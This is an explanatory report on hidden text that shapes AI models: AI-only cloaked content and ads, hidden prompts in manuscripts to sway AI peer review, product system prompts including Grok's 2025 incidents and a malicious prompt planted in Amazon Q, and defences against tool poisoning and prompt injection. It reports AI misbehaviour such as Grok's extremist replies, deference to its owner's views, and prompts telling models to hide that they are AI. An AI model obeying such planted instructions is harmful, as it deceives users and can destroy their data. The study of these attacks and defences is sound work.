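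Only 3.2–4.6% of sites changed their content for an AI tool, and 2.9% changed it for an invented research bot unrelated to AI, so most of the changes were not aimed at AI. The researchers then read the suspicious passages and found just four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Two served documentation for coding agents, a third served an introduction to its documentation, and the fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored text.

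According to Digiday, Time magazine works with the advertising technology company Mobian to convert its articles into Markdown and add advertisements written for AI agents. The ads look like lists of frequently asked questions about a brand and are labeled as sponsored. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* names Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute as the first advertisers, and describes the aim as shaping what AI assistants say about brands.

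Outsiders have confirmed parts of this. Vincent Schmalbach, quoted on Slashdot, requested one health article repeatedly from the same computer, changing only the User-Agent. Requests identifying as Chrome, Safari or Google's search crawler received the usual page, while those identifying as crawlers from Anthropic, Perplexity or OpenAI received Markdown. API Evangelist (2026) found an advertisement between the headline and the article in about a quarter of the Markdown pages it requested.

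The label discloses the advertisement to the model, but the person who asked the question learns about the sponsorship only if the model mentions it. They could not find the text by opening the article. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services also request each page as a browser and flag anything that appears only in the AI version.

Other publishers are also preparing separate text for AI readers. Roush (2026, *The Economist is testing content read by AI agents*) reports that the magazine is experimenting with versions of its marketing and sales material for agents. Chen and colleagues tested popular sites and found 19 that addressed AI systems in a Markdown version that any visitor could request. Three of those tried to steer the model, including a company that told AI assistants how to describe it and which categories not to put it in.

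The count of four cloaking sites is a minimum, because a site can check a visitor's network address as well as its name, and the researchers could not send requests from AI companies' own addresses. They did use Anthropic's real page-fetching tool for 326 pages, but mostly to study refusal, a far more common way of treating AI visitors differently.

About one site in five blocked a visitor that called itself an AI tool but served the same page to Chrome. The sites seem to be blocking mainly impostors, because Anthropic's real tool received 77% of the pages that the researchers' imitation could not get. When a tool is blocked, its model may answer from the error page, and doing so almost always changed the answer substantially in the researchers' tests.

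### Hidden text in academic papers

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI models in their manuscripts. Some peer reviewers for journals and conferences give the paper to an AI model and submit what it writes, so a hidden instruction can make the review more favorable.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found 18 manuscripts containing them on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Their authors had hidden the prompts in white or tiny text. Ten manuscripts contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and an instruction to mention only minor, easily fixed weaknesses.

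The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only known phrases and authors could include the instruction in the version they submit for review but leave it out of the one they post publicly. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers.

The idea apparently began with attempts to expose the weakness, not to cheat. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, traces it to a social media post in November 2024 and a paper the following month. Several of the manuscripts contain identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

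Some authors have defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin answers that a real trap would not benefit the author and could, for example, make the model review a different paper. One author partly conceded this point to the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2025). In hindsight, the author would have chosen a prompt that did not ask for praise, but worried that a reviewer would notice an odd prompt and work around it.

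Conference organisers have since found a way to keep the trap secret without favouring the author. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference where some reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a person was very unlikely to use both by chance.

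The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI must be higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of it. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing in connection with a paper submitted to the conference, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a result.

A person checked every flagged review, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.0001 that they wrongly flagged even one. They are less sure about the reviewers they missed. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the phrases or find the hidden text. The method was public for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught only reviewers who pasted a model's answer with little or no editing.

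NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist who sometimes converts papers to Word documents before reviewing them, saw the hidden text after converting one. He assumed that the authors were trying to cheat and rejected the paper, then reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online.

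The paper nearly missed out on a fair review because of the instruction, which its authors had not written. Sara Atito, an AI researcher who was both a reviewer and an author, found the same text in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper. That doesn't help an author whose reviewer assumes the author added the text and never asks the committee about it.

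## System prompts inside products

A product's system prompt reaches the model in every conversation, unlike most llms.txt files, which never reach one. The company usually keeps this text private and can change it without telling anyone.

### What a system prompt does

A system prompt turns a general-purpose model into a particular product, such as a tutor, a shopping assistant or a programming tool. It typically gives the model a role and a tone, lists the available tools and rules out certain requests. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content. When a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model refuses because the system prompt outranks the user's request. The user sees only the refusal and may take it for a limit of the model.

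The company that trained a model writes the system prompts for its own apps, and a business that builds a product on somebody else's model adds a system prompt of its own. OpenAI also lets users write instructions for a custom version of ChatGPT, although these rank below the company's rules. Inside a company, anyone with permission can edit the stored prompt, and anyone who can change the code that assembles the model's input can, in effect, edit it too.

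After someone edits an online chatbot's stored prompt, every new conversation begins with the new text. The model and the app on the user's phone stay the same, so there is no new version number to notice. Neumann and colleagues point out that Anthropic's prompts for Claude once permitted creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits, but within months prohibited graphic versions of it.

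Quick edits can also help users. In 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter people too much, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, which was faster than retraining the model.

A system prompt can change a model's answers considerably. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how often the values of Claude models biased their answers. Adding the public system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, cut the bias by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Simply asking Opus 4.7 not to give a biased answer had little effect. The system prompts did not make the models more open about the bias in their written reasoning. Researchers who test a model without its system prompt are therefore testing something slightly different from what the product's users get, and a later edit to the prompt could change the result again.

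A system prompt can add bias too. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial models with the same demographic details placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. It measured bias by how much the negative tone of the models' descriptions varied between groups. The models generally showed more bias when the details were in the system prompt, and the difference tended to be greater for larger models. This matters for products that put a user's profile in the system prompt to personalise replies, because the user may see neither the profile nor its effect. However, the experiment did not test the prompts of actual products.

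### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 in the morning. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it.

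xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI had blamed another unauthorized change in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

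On July 8, less than two months after those promises, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI attributed the behavior to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to "an upstream code path", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Such code runs before the model receives its input. The update brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the update made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones, and was independent of the underlying model. It was active for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

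Later accounts sometimes mix up the two incidents. Neumann and colleagues and Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, both attribute the July behaviour to unauthorized changes, the explanation xAI gave for the May incident. The two causes need different safeguards. Stricter editing permissions might have prevented the May incident. In July, by xAI's account, the instructions came from a software update, so a reviewer who read only the current prompt file could have missed them. To catch this kind of error, someone has to read the final text that the software assembles.

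The public files let outsiders follow xAI's repairs. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI deleted a line on July 9 that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, then added a similar line on July 12. On July 15 it removed a passage that permitted vulgarity and added one that required Grok to form its own view instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

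Willison (2025) quotes xAI's reason for the last of these edits. When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with the company. When asked for its surname, it also searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison could link to the exact change on GitHub, which he could not have done before May.

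However, outsiders could read only the prompts, not the upstream code that xAI blamed, so the explanation for July depends on the company's word. Musk complicated that explanation in a July 12 post, reproduced by Maginative, in which he said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political behaviour through the system prompt and blamed the underlying model for his lack of success. An edit to the prompt may have triggered the worst replies without being the only reason the model could produce them.

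### The outsider's prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an outsider inserted a prompt into an official release. Much like the product's regular system prompt, the inserted prompt would have reached the agent from inside the product, without a request from the user.

*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, explains how this happened. The extension's build system had a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it should have. The outsider used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

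According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent when a programmer opened the editor. AWS's bulletin does not mention what the agent was supposed to do next, but Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the commands were intended to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Nudge Security describes the change as a pull request, whereas AWS describes a direct commit with the token. In both accounts, nobody at Amazon stopped the text before customers received it.

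AWS reported that the code did no damage. A syntax error kept it from calling the agent, and AWS found no changes to its services or to customers' systems. The attacker's mistake therefore protected users, not Amazon's review. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It advised customers to remove copies of the old version because they still contained the inactive code.

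Because the prompt arrived in a numbered release, AWS could name the affected version and publish a hash identifying the file. Programmers could use these to check whether they had it. People who used Grok during the 16 hours in July had no version number to check.

### How developers change and record prompts

Companies seldom publish the history of a product's prompt, so the best figures on prompt maintenance come from open-source software. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub repositories up to August 2024. Each project had at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of development. The sample covers all kinds of prompts in the projects' code, not just system prompts, and includes templates for single tasks such as choosing a link from search results.

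Developers added new material in 30.1% of the edits and removed something in only 8.8%. Prompts therefore tend to accumulate instructions, much as instruction files in repositories do.

Developers often don't record why they change a prompt. Of 931 commits that changed a prompt, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt in the commit message, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Only the remaining 62, about 7% of all the commits, specifically described what changed or why. A language model picked out the relevant messages, so these counts may be slightly off. A developer who later wants to know why a line is in a prompt will usually not find the answer in the commit history.

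Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. One prompt contained the rule "Chapters should be a meaningful length and not short", and a developer later added "Keep it short!" A language model flagged 205 changes as possible contradictions, and two researchers confirmed 15 of them. Those 15 are about 1% of all the changes, but nobody checked the ones the model didn't flag.

Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to check whether prompt edits had their intended effect. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had test cases or example inputs that could be used to compare the model's answers before and after. Commercial developers may test more carefully than these projects did in 2024, but Neumann and colleagues observe that model developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts.

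### Which companies publish their prompts

Chan reports that, as of March 2026, xAI had published the system prompts for Grok 4's chat assistant, its assistant on X and its API, the interface that other developers use. Anthropic had published the prompts for Claude's website and its Android and iOS apps, but none for its API, presumably because the API adds no system prompt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published theirs.

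Companies that publish their system prompts may not publish all of them. Anthropic's list covers its chat apps but not Claude Code. In August 2025, three months after xAI promised to publish its prompts, exposed prompts contained instructions for a Grok persona to act as a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that a secret group controls the world. This suggests that xAI's public files were incomplete.

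Outsiders also find it hard to tell how soon a company updates its published prompt after changing the product. xAI's files have a dated history, but the dates show when xAI changed the public copy, which may not be when users began to receive the new text. Chan suggests comparing published prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, but cautions that extracted text can be unreliable.

People usually extract system prompts by persuading a model to reveal its instructions, and they share the results in public collections. Researchers depend heavily on these collections. Neumann and colleagues gathered 1,309 prompts in July 2025. Only 32 came from official sources, and 17 of those were Microsoft templates for other developers to adapt. Most of the rest (1,107) belonged to custom versions of ChatGPT.

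### What the prompts contain

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited system prompts from 88 commercial products, using six public collections of leaked and published prompts. To check that the prompts were genuine, they asked the collections' maintainers about their methods and compared copies of the same product's prompt from different sources. A Claude model proposed labels for individual instructions, six trained people screened the proposals, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as "problematic" only if all three experts agreed that it worked against users.

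By that standard, 34 of the 88 products (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. All but one also had at least one protective instruction, such as a ban on making things up. The table lists some of the problematic instructions, mostly paraphrased.

| Instruction in a commercial product's prompt | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|
| "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" | May believe that a person is replying |
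| Work the user's personal information subtly into replies and never reveal that it is being used | Does not learn what the product knows about them |
| If a command produces no visible result, assume that it worked and continue | May rely on a step that failed |
| If a requested action makes no sense, skip it without telling the user | May believe that the action happened |
| Refuse to discuss emotional topics and offer no guidance or support | Gets no help if they are in distress |

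The most common problem was instructions that reduced the user's control, which appeared in 18.2% of products. Many of these were in coding assistants and other agents, whose prompts told the model to carry out planned actions without asking the user first. The researchers set aside another 29 passages from 15 products as borderline. One forbids the model to end a conversation or suggest ending it.

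Problematic instructions account for only 74 of the 2,420 labels in the final results. (The paper's summary refers to 3,249 instructions, a number that the results do not explain.) The labels describe what a company wrote, which may differ from what its product did because a model may ignore an instruction. A product whose prompt has few protective instructions is not necessarily dangerous, because the model may have learned the same behaviour in training.

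Between 2024 and 2025, the average system prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, and the average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in the first quarter of 2025, fell to 19% in the third and rose to 29% in the fourth. Each quarter's figure covers different products, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies fixed their existing prompts.

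Anthropic did best, averaging 62.3 protective instructions and 0.1 problematic ones per product. An Anthropic model proposed the labels, which is not ideal, although people reviewed them. Venice was the only company with more problematic instructions than protective ones, averaging 3.0 and 2.0 per product.

### Secrecy and publication

Companies have some good reasons to keep a system prompt private. It may contain design work that a competitor could copy. Attackers planning a prompt injection could search it for weaknesses, and users who want forbidden content could learn which rules to work around. Lin and colleagues want outside scrutiny but accept that these concerns are partly legitimate.

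In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, 73% considered security risks a valid concern about publishing system prompts, and 57% said the same of misuse. Still, 89% wanted some transparency; 27% wanted the full prompt and 23% preferred a summary. The participants were mostly regular AI users, and 88% already knew or suspected that system prompts existed, so the general public might answer differently.

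The case for publication is that users can't judge a product's advice if they don't know whose interests its instructions favour. A published prompt also lets outsiders find mistakes and trace a change in behaviour to a particular line, as they could with some of Grok's July edits.

Keeping system prompts secret is less effective than it looks, because prompts extracted from many products are already public. An attacker can look them up or extract a fresh copy, while an ordinary user is unlikely to do either. The trade-secret argument for secrecy is stronger, since a competitor may have legal reasons not to use leaked text.

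Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies confidentially submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would publish whether a prompt met the standard but not the prompt itself. This would address instructions that a company wrote deliberately and left in place. It would do little about edits made after the audit unless the auditors also reviewed changes or could check the live text.

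### What laws and procurement rules require

In the United States, the main federal guidance applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025 requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies must apply the order.

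The memo requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, resources for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. If an agency decides it needs more information, it may also request system prompts, both the developer's and any that a reseller has added. The memo doesn't require anyone to publish them.

The executive order gives vendors a reason to disclose their system prompts. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A political instruction might therefore be acceptable in a public system prompt but not in a secret one.

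Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory throughout the agency in May. The memo does not apply to national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many agencies, has been drafting its own AI contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft listed system prompts among the inputs that would belong to the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a revised proposal, issued in June, exempts trade secrets from the contractor's duty to provide documentation. A vendor could presumably try to withhold a system prompt as a trade secret.

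Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to writing a report on each model that poses "systemic risk", a category that includes the most powerful models. The code's text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "providing the system prompt" among the report's contents. Developers give the report to the EU's AI Office unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. They may use a public link or a secure channel, so the office can have the full system prompt even when users can't see it.

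The code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, although one model can have several. Chan, a researcher, argues that developers must supply the prompts for all of their own products that use the model, because the office could not judge from a single prompt whether the safeguards fit the risks. Grok 4's chat prompt, for instance, contained a rule on political questions that its API prompt lacked. Chan's interpretation of the code is not official.

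Signing is voluntary. The European Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way for developers to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but a company can show it by other means.

Reporting under the code is also slow compared with a prompt edit. The faulty instructions in Grok were active for less than one day, while developers of the most capable models generally update their reports every six months, or sooner if something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They have five business days after confirming an update to give it to the office.

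Chan thinks the code probably does not cover the prompts of businesses that build products on someone else's model. The US memo applies to such a business only if it sells to a federal agency. Other law may still apply after harm occurs. Lin and colleagues cite a case where a Shanghai court sent two developers of an AI companion app to prison. The court found that they had written and changed system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit.

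## Review practices that would narrow the gap

Maintainers, employers and the makers of agent software can improve review without waiting for a law. Most of the practices below help with one or two of the four oversight questions: who wrote the text, who saw all of it before use, who is told when it changes, and who can tell afterwards that it shaped the result. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary code or small tests, so some practices have far better support than others.

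### A named owner

A GitHub project can use a file called CODEOWNERS to list who is responsible for particular files. If it lists a maintainer as the owner of AGENTS.md, GitHub requests that maintainer's review whenever a pull request changes the file, so it is clear who was supposed to read the change. A separate setting can block the change until the owner approves it.

Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, measured how this works for files in general. In October 2024, only 675 of the 10,000 most-starred repositories had a CODEOWNERS file. For 162 of these, the researchers examined the latest accepted pull request that changed an owned file. A listed owner had reviewed, approved or merged it in about 40% of cases, so a request alone is evidently easy to ignore. A mandatory rule might do much better, but the study did not record which projects required an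 owner's approval.

Ownership takes up owners' time. In the year after a project adopted CODEOWNERS, they did more review and approval work per pull request than before. Shanto and colleagues found that the median instruction file has had only one author, so the obvious owner is often the person proposing the change, and the project needs someone else to approve it.

An ownership rule covers only changes submitted through a pull request. It would not have stopped the malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, and it would have stopped the Miasma worm's direct commits only if the project had also banned direct commits.

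### Separate pull requests

Most changes to instruction files are in pull requests that also change other files, typically four. In *Does Order Matter*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If the same holds for instruction files, four extra files would lower those odds by about 30%.

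Putting the instruction change in its own pull request removes that competition, so it should make it clearer who saw the text. It may not help reviewers find more mistakes. Di Biase and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, gave 28 people the same code with three planted defects to review, either as one mixed pull request or as two separate ones. The 14 people with the mixed version found 20 defects in total and the other 14 found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Separation reduced false alarms from six to one.

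Rahman and colleagues also found that very small pull requests had higher rates of later bugs than those with around ten files, possibly because reviewers lacked context. A reviewer of a new build command in AGENTS.md needs to see the change to the build. If the two changes are in separate pull requests, these should link to each other and the maintainer should merge them together. Otherwise, agents will follow the wrong command until both are merged.

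Where splitting is impractical, the order of files matters a little. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which a file's position affected whether reviewers found one of the two planted defects. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, so an AGENTS.md in the top folder would usually appear early, while a SKILL.md several folders down might come last.

### A checklist for the reviewer

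A reviewer who opens a long new AGENTS.md may not know what to look for. The 16 kinds of concern in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* can serve as a starting point. Software can check the spelling and the links, which leaves roughly these questions for a person:

- Is every statement true of the project today, and does every file and command it mentions exist?
- Would an agent do something wrong without this line?
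- Does the team actually want this rule?
- What does an agent need to know that is missing?
- Could a test, a linter or a permission setting enforce the rule instead?
- Does the text give the agent new access or send it to an outside page?

The study did not test a checklist, but its counts suggest that one might help reviewers ask whether a rule should exist and whether software could enforce it. Reviewers seldom raised these questions, though they often pointed out missing content without prompting. The researchers propose that an AI reviewer could fix surface errors, then gather the project's history and interview a maintainer about the rest. This proposal is also untested, and AI reviewers' poor recall on these files is a reason to leave the final answers to the maintainer.

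A checklist takes time, and people can tick boxes without thinking. Its usefulness also depends on what reviewers are told to check. When Shanto and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a template of 16 subjects that an instruction file should cover, the share of those subjects present in its files rose from 18.7% to 82.8%. They also read 278 sections written by a version that had example files as well, and only 19.4% fully preserved what the projects' developers had intended. That version put a section on ownership in 97% of its files, whether or not it had information about who the owners were. A reviewer who checked only that the ownership section existed would have passed nearly all of the files.

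### Rules that software can enforce

An instruction never to edit the "generated" folder works only if the model follows it. The project could instead have the agent software reject such edits. Claude Code and Cursor can both run a small program, called a hook, that can block a command before the agent executes it. Similarly, a linter, which checks code against fixed rules, can replace an instruction to use logging instead of print.

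Enforcement also makes an outdated rule much easier to notice. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents followed an old instruction to use print while the tests kept passing. A linter with the same old rule would have reported an error in every module that used logging, and the team would have had to fix the rule.

Few projects seem to declare permission limits for agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found them in fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files, compared with 33% of the files it studied that automate tasks on GitHub. The first figure is rough because the program used to detect limits was unreliable and found only 31 genuine cases. Madatha also built a system that enforces permissions and blocks dangerous commands, then planted violations to confirm that each part caught what it should. These tests show that the software works as designed,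 but they don't show whether teams that use it have fewer accidents.

Somebody has to write and maintain each check, and an overly broad check will block legitimate work. Many rules, such as when to consult a maintainer before changing a public interface, require judgement and have to stay in prose. The enforcement settings also need an owner, since the Miasma worm used settings files to start its program.

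This practice removes the sentence, so nobody has to ask the four questions about it. A blocked command can also leave a record of the rule that blocked it, which an instruction file can't do.

### Checks on the tool's own server

The same idea applies to tool descriptions. Suppose a messaging tool's description includes the rule "always send reports to the finance channel". Anyone who can edit the description can redirect the reports. The developer could limit the description to what the tool does and have the server's code reject any destination that isn't on an approved list.

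Hao and Tan tested this approach on three sets of tools, for email, documents and cryptocurrency. Each set had an original server with common weaknesses and a hardened one. The hardened servers had no policy in their descriptions, checked sensitive inputs against approved lists and kept fuller logs. The changes took an average of 27 lines of code. They then attacked both versions in 36 runs per set of tools, using the same strict definition of success as in their main experiment.

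| Tools | Successful attacks, original server | Successful attacks, hardened server |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Email | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Attacks became less successful in two cases and more successful in the third. Hao and Tan attribute the increase to changes in the agent's behaviour that no one can predict by inspecting the code. Their code scanner had found 29 problems in the original servers and none in the hardened ones, so a clean scan did not guarantee safety.

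The experiment changed everything at once, so we can't tell how much the cleaner descriptions contributed. A smaller test favours the input checks. The researchers hid an attacker's address in an image, and with the original server, the agent sent its message there in all five runs. With the hardened server, it still sent a message every time but never to the attacker. When they put the attack in a tool description instead, it failed against both servers. These tests apparently used GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model.

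Input checks can't stop an attack that stays within the approved destinations. The server's developer also decides whether to include them, and a user who connects to somebody else's server usually can't confirm that the checks exist.

### Review when the code changes

The practices described so far begin when somebody edits the text. Instruction files also become wrong when nobody edits them, so Shanto and colleagues recommend reviewing them periodically, and whenever an agent makes an error or the repository changes in a relevant way.

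The researchers based the three triggers on the recorded histories of 448 files. About 65% of updates to CLAUDE.md files came in the same pull request as a code change. Among updates to GitHub Copilot's instruction files, 48% came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. These figures describe what developers already do. The researchers have not tested whether the triggers keep files more accurate, and they could not determine how often periodic checks should happen.

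For the second trigger, a project would review the related instructions whenever it changed its build commands, tests, folders, dependencies or interfaces. This would have prompted Supabase to check its React 18 instructions when it moved to React 19. OpenAI's case is even easier to automate, because a program can search the instruction files for the name of any deleted document. Treude and Baltes's search for stale names works similarly, although it raises false alarms.

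A reviewer also has to find every affected line. In projects with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, the two files covered almost the same subjects, but fewer than one in three of their section headings matched. Somebody who corrects the "Running tests" section in one file could easily miss the "Test commands" section in the other.

Busy projects change dependencies so often that reviewing the instructions each time could become a chore. A gradual change in convention, such as a move from print to logging over several months, may never set off a trigger. For the first trigger, Shanto and colleagues sensibly advise teams to find out whether the instructions contributed to an agent's error before adding another rule.

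### Fingerprints and renewed approval

A user who approves a tool or a file usually approves whatever it later becomes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since approval. Agent software can add one with a hash, the digital fingerprint of a text:

1. When the user approves a tool, the software collects the text that the model will receive, including the name, the description and the schema.
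2. It computes a hash of that text. The same text always produces the same hash, and an edit to even one character almost certainly produces a different one.
3. It stores the hash and a copy of the approved text.
4. Each time it loads the tool, it computes the hash of the text it has just received.
5. If the two hashes match, it gives the text to the model. If they differ, it holds the new text back, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

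Suppose a user approves a tool with the description "Looks up an invoice. Follow the payment rules at docs.example.com." An attacker later wants the agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address.

| What the attacker edits | Description received by the software | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As approved | Same | The tool loads |
| The description | Includes the new instruction | Different | The software asks the user |
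| The page at docs.example.com | As approved | Same | The tool loads, and the agent reads the new instruction on the page |

The hash covers the link's address but not the page behind it, so the page can change without new approval. AIR's test skill changed this way after it had passed the marketplace's checks. The software could also hash the linked page, but then every routine correction to the documentation would need approval. A developer could avoid the problem by including the rules in the approved text, but would then have to publish a new version whenever the rules change.

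A fingerprint alerts whoever checks it to a change, provided that the hash includes the description, but it can't show whether the first version was any good. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes an open-source tool that stores a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval of updates. If the server was already hostile at first use, the tool would protect the hostile configuration.

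Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in a check the small company runs on its own computers. The program stores hashes of 116 instruction and hook files, and each day it scans any that are new or different for signs of an attack. It caught all ten malicious files the company wrote to test it. It raises an alarm only if a changed file matches a known pattern, so a hostile instruction in plain language could still get through. Asking for approval of every change would remove that weakness but interrupt people more often.

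Nobody knows how often that would be for tool descriptions. Kraishan found a median of one day between changes among servers that changed, but the official registry doesn't record tool descriptions. Kraishan recommends that the registry start recording them, and that a server's move to a different host require the user's consent. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that rechecking mainly the servers with a history of changes leaves too many others uncovered. It recommends tying approval to the exact content and checking every server regularly.

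### Signatures and public logs

A fingerprint shows that a text changed, and a digital signature can show who published the new version. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that developers sign each tool's definition with a private key and that agent software reject any definition with an invalid signature. Any new version must be approved again. The definition can also include a hash of the technical contract for the service behind the tool, so that a change to the contract requires approval even if the tool's description stays the same.

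A signature identifies who wrote a text, or at least who published it. It doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, or an honest one whose software contains hidden code. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a validly signed tool that extracts text from documents. The tool extracted the text, but it also kept data from earlier requests and attached that data to later requests sent to a permitted destination. A security program from Meta blocked transfers to other destinations but missed this leak in every trial. The attack was in the tool's code, but signatures have the same limit for text, since a publisher can also sign a poisoned description.

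*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a public log that permanently keeps every signed version of a tool's schema. Anyone could look up which version a server offered on a given day. A similar system already exists for the certificates that identify websites. The paper states that the proposal is unvalidated, and a log of schemas would need to include the tools' descriptions to catch most tool poisoning.

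These schemes work best if many developers use the same one. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) argues that MCP itself should define how software decides which servers to trust, because otherwise every company will build its own incompatible version. The necessary checks can run on top of MCP without changing any of its messages, so the main obstacle is getting developers to agree on a standard.

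### A record of what the agent had read

After an agent does something unexpected, an investigator needs to know which texts were in its context at the time. File names aren't enough, because somebody may have edited the files since. A useful log would store a copy of each text, its hash, the time it entered the context and every tool call that followed.

Madatha's system keeps a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The log also needs protection because a full copy of the context can contain passwords, customer data and private code. Storing everything takes space, but software can save repeated text once and refer to it by its hash.

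Such a log records what was present, which answers only part of the fourth question. It can show more when an agent copies something. In Hao and Tan's image test, the record showed the attacker's address entering the context and then appearing as the destination of a message. A log can't show in the same way whether an instruction to use print had an effect, because the agent might have used print anyway. To find out, somebody would have to run the task again with and without the instruction, as Xu and Wu did. The log preserves what they would need for that.

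### How much people can read

Several of these practices require a person to read something, and agents receive far more text than people will read. In the Claude Code session described earlier, a request that took a few seconds to type involved about 16,000 tokens before the first edit. That is roughly 12,000 words, or 50 minutes at a normal reading speed, and much of it was code, which is slower to read.

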